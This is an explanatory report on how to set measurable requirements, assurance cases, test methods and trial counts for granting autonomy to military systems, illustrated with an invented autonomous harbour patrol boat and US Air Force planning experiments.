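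In *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, Middleton (2021) shows how to make vague requirements measurable. In one example, an uncrewed ground vehicle must hold its assigned place in a formation for 95% of manoeuvres. Middleton defines that place as 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of or behind it. The uncrewed vehicle must also start and stop within 10 seconds of the friendly vehicle, match its speed to within 5 metres per second, and send a message explaining why whenever it is out of place. Another example requires "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats while "minimizing" transmitted power. Middleton replaces these words with a ranked list of threats, a minimum of four to jam at once, and limits on the direction, width and strength of the beam.

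The longer formation requirement is much easier to test, but it omits the 95% figure. The vehicle must start back towards its place within 10 seconds of leaving it, but there is no limit on how often it may leave. The requirement also doesn't specify terrain or weather, although Middleton lists stated conditions among the eight qualities of a good requirement. Even with precise distances, the requirement still needs an error limit and an operating envelope.

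Testers also need measures that explain a failure. The percentage of time a vehicle spent in formation doesn't show why it was out of formation the rest of the time. Middleton recommends recording its actual spacing, the spacing it perceived, and any safety warnings. If the first two differ, the vehicle misjudged its position. If they agree and a warning was active, it may have correctly left formation to avoid a ditch.

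The Department of Defense advises people writing requirements to state what the system must achieve rather than how, to ask for the minimum capability needed, to specify which decisions the system will make, and to write down their assumptions. It also wants people who have tested autonomous behaviour to help write the requirements, because they are likely to notice a missing pass criterion before the requirements go into a contract.

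### The patrol boat's claims

In the invented example, the navy's first draft says that the boat "operates autonomously in harbour". This covers all four of the boat's functions, so the navy begins with navigation alone. It proposes that the boat should follow its patrol route with the supervisor ashore on the loop. The five parts of the grant become five claims:

| Part of the grant | Claim | Result that would count against it |
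|---|---|---|
| Function | The boat comes within 50 metres of another vessel in no more than 1 encounter in 1,000 | Close passes at a higher rate |
| Operating envelope | The first claim holds by day and night, in waves up to 1 metre and visibility of at least 1 kilometre; when conditions get worse, the boat stops and reports within 60 seconds in at least 99 cases out of 100 | More close passes at night, or a boat that carries on patrolling in fog |
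| Supervision | After the supervisor orders a stop, the boat is stationary within 20 seconds in at least 999 cases out of 1,000 | Late or ignored orders |
| Worst consequence | No navigation fault can take the boat above 5 knots or unlock its gun | A single case of either |
| Time and area without contact | After losing its radio link, the boat stays in its patrol area and anchors within 10 minutes in at least 99 cases out of 100 | A boat that wanders off or keeps moving |

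The navy must still define an encounter, perhaps as any vessel that comes within 200 metres. Otherwise a contractor could lower the rate of close passes by counting distant vessels as encounters. The navy must also decide whether the limits are acceptable. If the boat meets 50 vessels a day, a limit of 1 close pass in 1,000 encounters allows an average of one every 20 days. A harbour master can judge that figure more easily than a level of autonomy. How many trials each limit requires is a separate statistical question.

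Trials alone cannot establish the claim about the worst consequence. One failure would refute it, but no number of successes can show that a failure is impossible. Engineers would also have to examine the design, which would be much easier with a mechanical speed limiter and a physical lock on the gun than with software controls.

Warnings need their own claims, stated separately for day and night, because "warns vessels autonomously" would hide any difference between the two. Suppose the navy requires the boat to warn at least 90% of attackers and no more than 1% of harmless vessels. In the trial of 1,000 approaches, its software flagged 9 of the 10 attackers by day and 3 of the 790 harmless vessels, or 0.4%. At night it flagged 6 of the 10 attackers and 12 of the 190 harmless vessels, or 6%. The software met both limits by day, though ten attackers are too few to confirm the 90% rate, and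 it missed both at night.

### The assurance case

Someone must then show that the separate results justify granting the proposed autonomy. An assurance case is a structured document that sets out this reasoning so that others can check it. The Department of Defense describes a common form made up of claims, arguments and evidence.

The team starts with a top-level claim, such as "the boat can safely navigate its patrol under this grant". It divides this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, like the five in the table. It then gathers evidence for each claim from sources such as trials, simulations, design documents or mathematical proofs about the software. Finally, it writes out the argument for why the evidence supports each claim and why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

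Next, the team looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Perhaps every craft in the trials had a metal hull that showed up clearly on radar, but the harbour is full of plastic kayaks. The team can run new trials with kayaks, keep the boat out of areas where people paddle, or explain why the camera will detect them. It should do all this while engineers are still building the boat and can change the design.

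The argument tends to be the weakest part. Evidence can be wrong too, if an instrument drifts or a simulation is inaccurate, but an auditor can check the instrument or repeat the run. An argument can be faulty even when every trial record is correct. Suppose the boat's radar misses 1 small craft in 100, and so does its camera. The contractor argues that the boat will fail to detect a craft only when both miss it, which should happen with 1 craft in 10,000. That figure is right only if the two sensors fail independently. If heavy rain causes every miss and affects both sensors at once, the boat will miss 1 craft in 100, a hundred times the contractor's estimate.

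People can also extend the evidence further beyond the tested conditions when they understand the machine better. Porter and colleagues compare a simple pressure mine with one that combines data from several kinds of sensor. Both decide whether to explode, but engineers know exactly what sets off the pressure mine, so they can predict its behaviour in untested conditions. With the other mine, they must either test those conditions or assume that it will behave as it did before. They must assume even more about agentic systems, which choose their own steps.

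Combining confidence across claims is also difficult, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. If officials are 95% sure of each of five claims, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how much the possible errors overlap. An assurance case for a complex system may contain hundreds of claims, and reviewers can lose track of which ones matter most.

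### Why navigation trials do not support firing

Suppose the boat completes 2,000 encounters without a close pass, and the navy's assurance case for navigation is sound. A sponsor might suggest that this record justifies letting the boat fire by itself.

The record is partly relevant to firing because it shows that the boat can determine its position, run for long periods without a computer crash, and stop when ordered. A boat that failed at any of these should not have a gun. But in all 2,000 encounters the right response was to keep clear, whether the other vessel was a ferry or an attacker. The boat never had to tell them apart, so its success is not evidence that it can.

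The people on the other vessels also behave differently. A ferry's captain wants to avoid a collision and will usually turn away if the boat makes a mistake, so a clean record is partly due to other crews. An attacker will try to look like a ferry, and will change tactics after learning how the boat identifies threats. Navigation also has a safe fallback, since the boat can usually stop and call for help when its software can't interpret a situation, while a shot can't be recalled after it is fired.

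Permission to fire would therefore need its own claims about identification, aim, what lies behind the target, and whether the supervisor can intervene in time. Task-based certification, in which officials approve a system one task at a time, follows the same reasoning. The navy already has some evidence on identification from its earlier trial, in which half the vessels the boat flagged as attackers were harmless.

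## Choosing a test method for each question about autonomy

The claims about the invented patrol boat need different kinds of evidence. Testers can estimate how often its software recognises an attacker by showing it thousands of pictures, but they can't use pictures to find out whether a software fault could unlock the boat's gun.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes 29 methods that help with testing autonomy. A grid uses crosses to show which of 15 challenges, such as safety, data and test coverage, each method helps with. A method with more crosses isn't necessarily better. Live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment with simulation, has 14 crosses, while formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, has only 4. But a proof can cover every case of a rule, which no trial can do. The grid also doesn't match methods to levels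 of autonomy, so a navy can't use it to look up which tests would justify letting a boat fire unsupervised. The department doesn't claim that all 29 methods together would be enough.

A test team therefore has to start from the question it needs to answer:

| Question | Method | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a component recognise things correctly? | Tests on held-out data | How often it is right on new examples of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar conditions, and what the system does with the answer |
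| Where does performance break down? | Designed experiments and boundary search in simulation | Which conditions, alone or together, cause failures | Whether the real system fails in the same places |
| Does the simulation match reality? | Live and simulated runs under the same conditions | Agreement within a stated margin, where testers compared the two | Conditions without live runs |
| Can the system ever break a named rule? | Formal verification | No sequence of events in the model breaks the rule | Whether the model and the rule are right |
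| What could go wrong between the parts? | System-theoretic process analysis | Dangerous interactions that engineers can remove or testers can try | How likely each one is, and any that the analysts missed |
| Why did the system choose that action? | Recording of internal decisions (cognitive instrumentation) | Whether a result came from sound sensing and reasoning or from luck | Components whose records nobody can interpret |
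| Can an opponent mislead it? | Adversarial testing | Which attacks work and which fail | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Does the whole force achieve its mission? | Operational testing with live, virtual and constructive elements | Typical crews can do the job with the system in realistic conditions | Rare events, and missions outside the trial |

### Recognising things: held-out data

Held-out data are labelled examples that developers keep away from a program while it learns. Without them, a program could score well by memorising its training examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers set aside 10% to 30% of their examples for the final test. They might split the rest into five parts, train the program on four, check it on the fifth, and repeat until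 each part has served as the check. Because developers use these checks to improve the program, the scores tend to overstate how well it performs. They run it on the examples they set aside only when they have finished improving it. An outside test team should have a further set that the developers have never used.

How the developers divide the examples also matters. Suppose the navy in the invented example has 50,000 pictures from videos of 200 vessels. If the developers divide the pictures at random, almost identical frames of the same ferry will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the program may memorise that ferry. They should put all the pictures of each vessel in the same set. Even then, every picture comes from the same harbour. The department wants the sets to be statistically similar, which makes the score a fair measure for this harbour but not for another port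 with different boats and light. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the US Department of the Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data.

Testers can apply the same principle to a physical course. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes trials in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which small drones had to navigate without GPS. For the first experiment, in April 2016, testers built a mock warehouse inside a hangar from scaffolding, tarpaulins and cardboard boxes. They told the competing teams what kinds of obstacle to expect and how wide the gaps could be, but moved the obstacles and starting points between trials so that no team could tune its drone to one layout. Three later experiments added natural terrain, structures, changes in light, and flights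 between indoors and outdoors.

Varying the course makes results harder to compare. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025), which covers small drones in dense urban areas, specifies the apparatus, procedure and measures for each test and publishes benchmark results, so another team can repeat the tests. A programme can use both a standard course to compare drones and an unseen course to find out whether a drone copes with something new.

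An F1 score can also mislead. Developers often use it to combine precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, which treats the two as equally important. The boat's software had a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%, for an F1 score of 0.6. A program with the two figures reversed would get the same score but miss 10 of the 20 attackers instead of 5.

The most serious mistake is to cite a detector's accuracy as proof that a weapon can engage targets safely, because identification is only one of the claims that must be supported before the weapon is permitted to fire. CNAS, a Washington research institute, warns in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that technical measures of a module, or even of a whole system, may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

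### Finding where performance breaks down

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they need a way to choose which ones to test.

Suppose the invented boat's testers want to cover six conditions, each with two settings: day or night, calm or choppy water, light or heavy traffic, dry weather or rain, metal or plastic hulls, and slow or fast approaches. That makes 64 combinations. They could run only seven, the easiest one and six others that each differ from it in one condition, but they would miss any fault that appears only when two harder conditions occur together. For example, if the boat fails only on plastic hulls at night, this plan will never reveal the fault, because it tests plastic hulls only by day.

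A designed experiment changes several conditions at once in a planned pattern. With a standard pattern of 16 of the 64 combinations, testers can estimate the effect of each condition without confusing it with the joint effect of any two conditions. They can't tell some of the joint effects apart, so they add runs to separate the ones that look important. The department calls this sequential testing because earlier results determine which runs come next.

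Boundary search automates the same idea in simulation, where many runs are practical. The computer first tries widely spaced conditions and fits a surrogate model, a simple statistical approximation of how the results depend on the conditions. It then looks for conditions where the results change sharply, adds runs there, updates the surrogate and repeats. The testers don't need to understand how the autonomous system works inside, so the method is useful for systems that use machine learning.

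In the invented example, the boat might pass too close to other vessels in nearly every simulated run when visibility is below 500 metres, and in almost none when it is above 900. More simulated runs in thick fog or on a clear day would add little, because the testers already know what will happen. The proposed operating envelope allows the boat to work in visibility of 1 kilometre or more, only 100 metres above the level at which close passes become rare in simulation. If the simulated fog obscures the camera's view slightly less than real fog does, the boat could pass too close to other vessels in conditions the envelope allows. The testers should therefore use some of their few live runs at around 1 kilometre.

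In a boundary search, the computer picks difficult conditions, so the failure rate among its runs doesn't measure how often a system will fail in service. A 40% failure rate in the search doesn't mean that the boat would fail in 40% of its encounters. To estimate the failure rate in service, testers need runs that include each condition as often as it occurs in the harbour.

### Checking a simulation against live runs

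Simulated results are useful only if the simulation behaves enough like the real system for the purpose at hand. To validate it, testers run the system live under selected conditions, recreate those conditions in the simulation, and compare the results. The Department of Defense tells them to compare the spread of results as well as the average. If the invented boat passes other vessels at an average of 120 metres both live and in simulation, but its live distances vary twice as much as its simulated ones, the simulation will understate the number of passes closer than 50 metres.

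When simulated and live results disagree, the fault usually lies in the simulation's models or assumptions. Engineers correct these and repeat the earlier simulated tests to see which conclusions still hold. They should keep some live runs out of this process. If engineers adjust the simulated waves until they match ten live runs, those runs can't also serve as independent evidence that the waves are right.

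Validation often goes wrong in the statistics. *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a study of non-military drones, tested nine manoeuvres, including tunnel flight and landing, 20 times each in simulation and 20 times in reality. It found no significant difference in success rates (p = 0.758) and concluded that overall performance was "statistically equivalent". The test does not support that conclusion, because a comparison with too few runs can miss a real difference. Suppose the invented boat avoids a collision in 19 of 20 simulated runs and 15 of 20 live ones. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.18, which most researchers would not call significant, even though the boat failed five times as often in the live runs.

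The drone study also compared the average across all nine manoeuvres. If a simulation makes landing too easy and tunnels too hard, the two errors can cancel out in the average. Testers who want to show equivalence should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, then check for each important condition whether the data rule out a larger one.

Even after validation, a thousand simulated runs provide less evidence than a thousand live ones, because the simulated runs share the same errors. If the invented boat's radar loses small craft in heavy spray and the simulation leaves out spray, the simulated boat might hit one craft in 1,000 encounters while the real one hits one in 50. A million more simulated runs would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. If the simulation has no random elements, repeating a run with the same starting conditions adds no information.

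Missing details in a simulation are more dangerous when the system uses machine learning. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that learned models may respond to features of their surroundings that people consider irrelevant and so leave out of simulations. Small errors in the timing of sensor signals can also change a system's behaviour. Testers should run the system's actual software on its intended processors wherever they can, but software that can make decisions only in real time may behave unrealistically when they speed the simulation up. The department also acknowledges that known methods can't validate a simulation for conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour may change abruptly there. Testers often want to use simulation for those same conditions, such as attacks by large numbers of advanced weapons.

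Testers still need simulation, because some situations are too numerous or dangerous to stage. The department recommends alternating between simulation and live testing. Testers run large batches of simulations to find the most informative conditions, check those with a few accurate but expensive tests, and correct the simulation. They then repeat the process with more of the system included. The department prefers simulations that the government owns, so that developers don't control the evidence about their own products. CNAS wants the department to supply common, validated tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build and check its own.

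### Proving that a system can't break a rule

In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to show whether a design obeys a precisely stated rule. In model checking, a common form, they describe the system as a set of states and the events that move it between states, and a program then explores every state the system can reach.

For the invented boat, the rule might be that the gun never unlocks without the supervisor's current approval. A very simple model includes only whether the gun is locked, whether approval is present, and whether the radio link is up, which gives eight possible states. Suppose the checking program finds a sequence in which the supervisor approves a shot, the link drops, she withdraws her approval, and the boat unlocks the gun because it never received the withdrawal. Testers might have run the boat for months without dropping the link at that moment. The engineers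 could make every approval expire after a few seconds or whenever the link fails, then run the check again.

A proof covers only the rule and the model that the engineers wrote, so "formally verified" means little unless the team states both. The boat could obey this rule perfectly and still kill a ferry's passengers if the supervisor approved the wrong target. A rule that the boat must never fire at a ferry would be much harder to check, because nobody can define "ferry" exactly in terms of a camera's pixel values.

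Neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern image recognition, are harder to verify than hand-written rules. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's outputs will stay within limits for a defined range of inputs. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, but notes that large language models are orders of magnitude bigger. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can build up.

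Formal verification works best on small, critical parts such as gun locks, speed limits and stop commands. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) point out that proving that some classes of problem can't occur makes some physical tests unnecessary. Testers can use the time this saves on questions that require a trial.

### Looking for faults between the parts

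A system can cause an accident even when every part works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find such accidents on paper. It treats safety as a matter of keeping control of the system as well as preventing breakdowns.

The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, such as a collision, and the hazardous situations that could lead to one. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be unsafe if it is not given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each case.

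The command to stop the invented boat can go wrong even if the camera, the radio and the brakes each pass their own tests. The supervisor may not send it because the boat's video software freezes on the last good picture when the radio signal weakens, so she sees only empty water. She may send it as the boat crosses a shipping lane, leaving the boat motionless in front of a tanker. Or the boat may lose the order if its computer restarts after stopping, and resume its patrol.

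The Department of Defense reports a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts did STPA after the aircraft had been through the required airworthiness and safety processes, but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some instructions for passing control between the person and the software were ambiguous, the protection against unsafe flying was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for handing control back safely "may not be so safe".

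This is good evidence that the standard reviews had missed important problems. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, since any group of experts given more time might have found some of the same problems. The results depend heavily on who takes part, and the method doesn't produce probabilities. A team that finds 50 issues may have looked harder than a team that finds 10, so the counts don't show which aircraft is more dangerous. A completed analysis doesn't show that a system is safe, either. Each scenario still needs a design change, a trial, or an official's decision to accept the risk.

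### Recording why a system acted

Suppose the invented boat turns away from a ferry in good time, and the testers record a success. But the boat's internal log shows that it never detected the ferry. It turned because it had reached a corner of its patrol route, and would otherwise have kept going.

The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build recorders into the system to capture what its sensors received, what its software concluded about its surroundings, which actions it considered and which it chose. Testers can use these records to tell whether a failure came from a faulty sensor, a coding error, a poor algorithm or too little training data, and therefore who needs to fix it. They also need to check whether successes came from good decisions made for valid reasons, because the department warns that a model may simply be "getting lucky"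 on a small number of test cases.

A log can show exactly which hand-written rule a system applied, but a neural network's log may contain millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Testers can then use methods that estimate which parts of an input most affected the output. For example, a saliency map marks the areas of a picture where a small change would alter the output most. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

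These explanations approximate the system's reasoning rather than record it, so testers should use them to decide what to test next. If a saliency map suggests that the boat's software recognises attackers by the orange safety markers on the navy's target craft, the team can remove the markers and repeat the runs. This is metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known way. It works even when nobody knows the right answer for each input.

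A test team can't add recorders at the last minute if the contractor owns the software and its interfaces, so the contract has to provide for them. Recorders take up space and power, and engineers often remove diagnostic equipment before a system enters service. The department suggests leaving this equipment in AI systems, because each retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably.

### Trying to mislead the system

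In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to beat the system, whereas most tests only vary the conditions. The team looks for weaknesses and changes its methods as it learns. It may jam or fake signals, alter objects so that software misidentifies them, break into the system's computers, or exploit the system's predictable behaviour.

The team attacking the invented boat might fit its craft with fishing gear, follow closely behind a ferry, or send a false radio identity. It might also notice that the boat always turns right to avoid a collision, and use a harmless vessel to make it turn away from the harbour entrance. None of these attacks requires a fault in the boat's image recognition.

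In some flight tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight, the pilot deliberately tried to break the aircraft's set limits, which is a simple form of deliberate attack. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on the system being tested, Guardrails, a safety layer that intervenes before the aircraft breaks a limit (a form of runtime assurance). The team tried various combinations of limits in flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot in the loop. Guardrails passed all 14 test points.

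The pilot's attempts make this a more demanding test than ordinary flying. But 14 is a small number, and the trial tested the safety layer, not the judgement of an AI pilot. It also did not test the safety layer against an enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. An opponent might defeat the safety layer by feeding false positions to the aircraft, even if no pilot could defeat it.

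A failed attack shows only that one team, with its particular skills, time and knowledge of the system, did not succeed. Reports often shorten this to "resistant to attack", but it would be more useful to state how long the attackers had, whether they had seen the software, and which methods they tried. A real enemy may have more time and access than the test team, for example by capturing a boat and studying it for a year.

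### Testing the whole force

Staging a whole mission with real crews, other units and an enemy is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers combine live, virtual and constructive testing. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people use simulators. In constructive testing, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment.

For the invented boat, the navy could put one real boat on a closed stretch of water and connect it to a supervisor ashore. Her screen would also show three boats that trainees are steering in simulators, plus 40 computer-generated fishing vessels and a group of computer-generated attackers. The navy could then see whether one person can manage four boats in a crowded harbour, without hiring 40 fishing crews. It would still have to decide how to measure her performance.

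Teams usually begin with simulation and add real equipment as the system improves. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes how software for VISTA moves from simulation, to tests with the aircraft's hardware connected to a simulation, to live flight. One team took a new kind of neural network to live autonomous flight within six months. The Department of Defense suggests testing the software on cheaper substitutes, starting with an aircraft as simple as a foam hobby plane. A crash then costs less, but the substitute may handle differently from the final aircraft or have less computing power.

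Testers must record which parts of the system each simulated object exercised. If the computer sends the map positions of the 40 simulated fishing vessels directly to the boat's navigation software, the camera and radar don't detect them. A report that the boat "avoided 41 vessels" would then be accurate about its steering but misleading about its ability to detect vessels, because it had to detect only the one real vessel.

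Operational tests can reveal problems that remain after years of engineering tests. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes a civil example, ACAS Xa, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. After simulations and two major developmental flight tests, the developers flew it across the United States for nine months on routine flights, where it met ordinary traffic that had not been arranged for the test. They found that they still needed to update the logic for its traffic alerts and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft.

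A successful mission doesn't prove that the autonomous part worked well. An experienced supervisor may have corrected the boat ten times, or the attackers may have chosen a route that any boat could have covered. Evaluators need the internal records and a count of human interventions to tell these cases apart. Operational tests are also too slow and costly to cover many conditions, so they can't replace the broader tests that come before them.

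### Two US Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has published results from two experiments on AI that drafts battle plans, part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software recommended plans and people remained in charge, so the experiments tested a planning aid rather than a machine that acts by itself.

In DASH 2, a 2025 Air Force experiment, teams worked on about 20 problems. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated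 that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

Not all the plans would have worked, and Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future", according to Breaking Defense. At 70% validity, 6,000 plans would include 1,800 bad ones, and sorting them could use up much of the time the software saved. The 6,000 plans are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they amount to 300 answers to each of 20 problems, so the experiment sampled only about 20 situations. The predicted improvement to 90% needs a test on new problems, because engineers who have seen the mistakes can easily find an adjustment that fixes those particular mistakes.

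DASH 3 produced more impressive figures. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software generated plans that took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid in 97% of cases, compared with 48% for people's plans. The Air Force's team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), but Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning programs made subtle errors.

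The gap between 97% and 48% is large enough to support using such software to suggest plans. But the comparison is between the best of several programs and people's usual performance, and picking the winner after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate how well it will do next time. A fairer test would give the winning program and the best human team a fresh set of problems. A plan judged viable may still fail against an enemy who reacts, so testing whether it works requires an operational test.

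If officials wanted the software to issue orders itself, they would need answers to most of the other questions in the table, some of which may not have a test method yet. For agentic AI systems in command and control, Richard and colleagues distinguish methods that testers can use now, methods that exist but still need validation for such systems, and problems with no identified candidate method. They argue that agentic systems, by design, weaken the assumptions about behaviour that both old and new methods rely on. For instance, a designed experiment requires testers to list the conditions that matter, but an agent that chooses its own tools and sources may depend on something that isn't on the list. Where no method can test a claim, a high score on a different question doesn't establish it. Officials can instead narrow the autonomy they grant so that it no longer depends on that claim,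 for example by letting the software draft orders but requiring an officer to issue them.

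## How many trials a claim needs

Once officials know which claims a grant of autonomy depends on, testers can work out how many trials each claim needs. The number depends mainly on how rare failures have to be, but also on how sure the officials want to be and how many failures the trials produce.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest case is a run of trials with no failures. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, it passes any one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a clean run of 100 is poor evidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

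Testers need a run so long that a system with failure rate p would probably not complete it. To have confidence C that the true rate is below p, they need the chance of such a lucky run to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

They then take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. The exact figures are:

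| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59 | 93 |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A claim that is ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. For a 1% limit, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of trials from 299 to 459.

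Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system meets the limit.

The rule also gives the claim that an existing test record can support. Forty harbour crossings without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The safety layer on the X-62A aircraft passed 14 test points in 2024. These were not independent trials in typical conditions, but even if they had been, they would rule out only failure rates above 19%.

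A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 473, because testers must also account for the chance that a bad system fails exactly once. They should decide before testing how many failures they will allow. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the run to 473, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

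The same reasoning gives bounds for records with several failures. In the invented example, the patrol boat's software flagged 9 of 10 attackers by day. That matches the 90% rate the navy wanted, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 61%. To support the 90% claim, the software would have to flag 29 of 29 attackers, or 45 of 46.

### The patrol boat's claims

The navy in the invented example set five claims for navigation. At 95% confidence, with no failures, they need the following trials:

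| Claim | Failures allowed | Clean trials needed | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 50 metres from other vessels | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 days, at 50 encounters a day |
| Stops and reports when conditions get worse | 1 in 100 | 299 | Depends on how many changes the testers can stage |
| Stops within 20 seconds of an order | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours, at 5 minutes per order |
| Anchors after losing its radio link | 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours, at 10 minutes per trial |
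| No navigation fault can take it above 5 knots or unlock its gun | None | No number is enough | None |

The 2,000 encounters without a close pass are too few to support the first claim. They give 86% confidence that close passes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, or 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than about 1 in 670. The navy also wants the claim to hold both by day and at night, so it needs 2,995 encounters without a close pass in each condition, or 5,990 in all.

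A good boat can also fail the test. If its true rate is 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the navy requires, it has a 26% chance of at least one close pass in 2,995 encounters. The same boat would pass 92% of the time under a plan that allows one close pass in 4,742 encounters. The longer trial may be worth running, since rejecting a good boat could leave the harbour unguarded.

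These navigation trials are long but feasible, except for the claim that allows no failures. Testing unsupervised firing would be much harder. Suppose the navy would accept no more than one attack on a harmless vessel in 100,000 approaches. Testers would need about 300,000 approaches without such an error, which would take more than 20 years at 40 a day. In many of those approaches, crews would also have to behave in ways that a computer could mistake for an attack. Live trials alone cannot support either this claim or the one about the gun lock.

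### Independent trials

The zero-failure rule assumes that trials are independent, but trials that share the same weather, crew or route may repeat much of the same evidence. In the invented example, a team might run 300 encounters in 30 sessions of ten. If the conditions in a session decide whether all ten succeed or all ten fail, the team effectively has 30 trials. A clean record then rules out only failure rates above 9.5%, instead of 1%. In practice the dependence would probably be weaker, and the right figure would lie between the two.

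Software failures often come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several causes. A vehicle may enter conditions that trigger the same fault repeatedly, the surroundings may become steadily more stressful, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. In the last case, a boat that misreads its position after one close pass may have three more close passes before anyone restarts its computer.

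*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) states that independence is a more reasonable assumption when the system must act only rarely and when both it and its surroundings effectively reset in between. The trials of the boat's response to a lost radio link come close to meeting these conditions if the team restarts the boat each time and varies its position, speed and the state of the sea, but sixty days of continuous patrol do not.

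### Conditions, and what an average hides

The rule estimates a failure rate for the mix of conditions the testers used, so that mix must match the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in service. If the range crew tests only on calm weekday mornings, the boat's 2,995 encounters without a failure support a claim only about those conditions.

Even when trials include the correct mix of conditions, the average can hide a dangerous one. Suppose 2% of the invented boat's encounters happen on rainy nights, when it passes too close 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% in all other conditions. Its average rate is 0.98 × 0.02% + 0.02 × 3%, or about 0.08%, which meets the navy's limit of 0.1%. But on a rainy night with 20 encounters, the boat has a 46% chance of passing too close at least once.

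Testing might not reveal this. A trial of 3,000 encounters in realistic proportions would include only about 60 on rainy nights. The boat has a 16% chance of completing those 60 without a close pass, and even that result would rule out only rates above about 5% on rainy nights. The average also depends on the mix of encounters. If the navy moved the boat to a port where a fifth of encounters happened on rainy nights, its average rate would rise to about 0.6%, six times the limit.

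Testers can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each important condition. They might run 299 encounters on rainy nights, far more than the realistic share, and then weight the results by how often such nights occur. They can't do this for every combination of conditions, because running 2,995 encounters in each of the 64 considered earlier would take more than ten years at 50 a day. Officials therefore have to choose a few conditions that need their own evidence, and either rely on a statistical model for the others or exclude them from the operating envelope.

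### Software changes

The rule also holds only if every trial tests the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the same version of the software. If the invented boat's contractor updates the software weekly, each version meets only 350 vessels. A week without a close pass rules out close-pass rates above about 0.85%. Even ten years of such weeks would not give direct evidence that any one version's rate is as low as 1 in 1,000.

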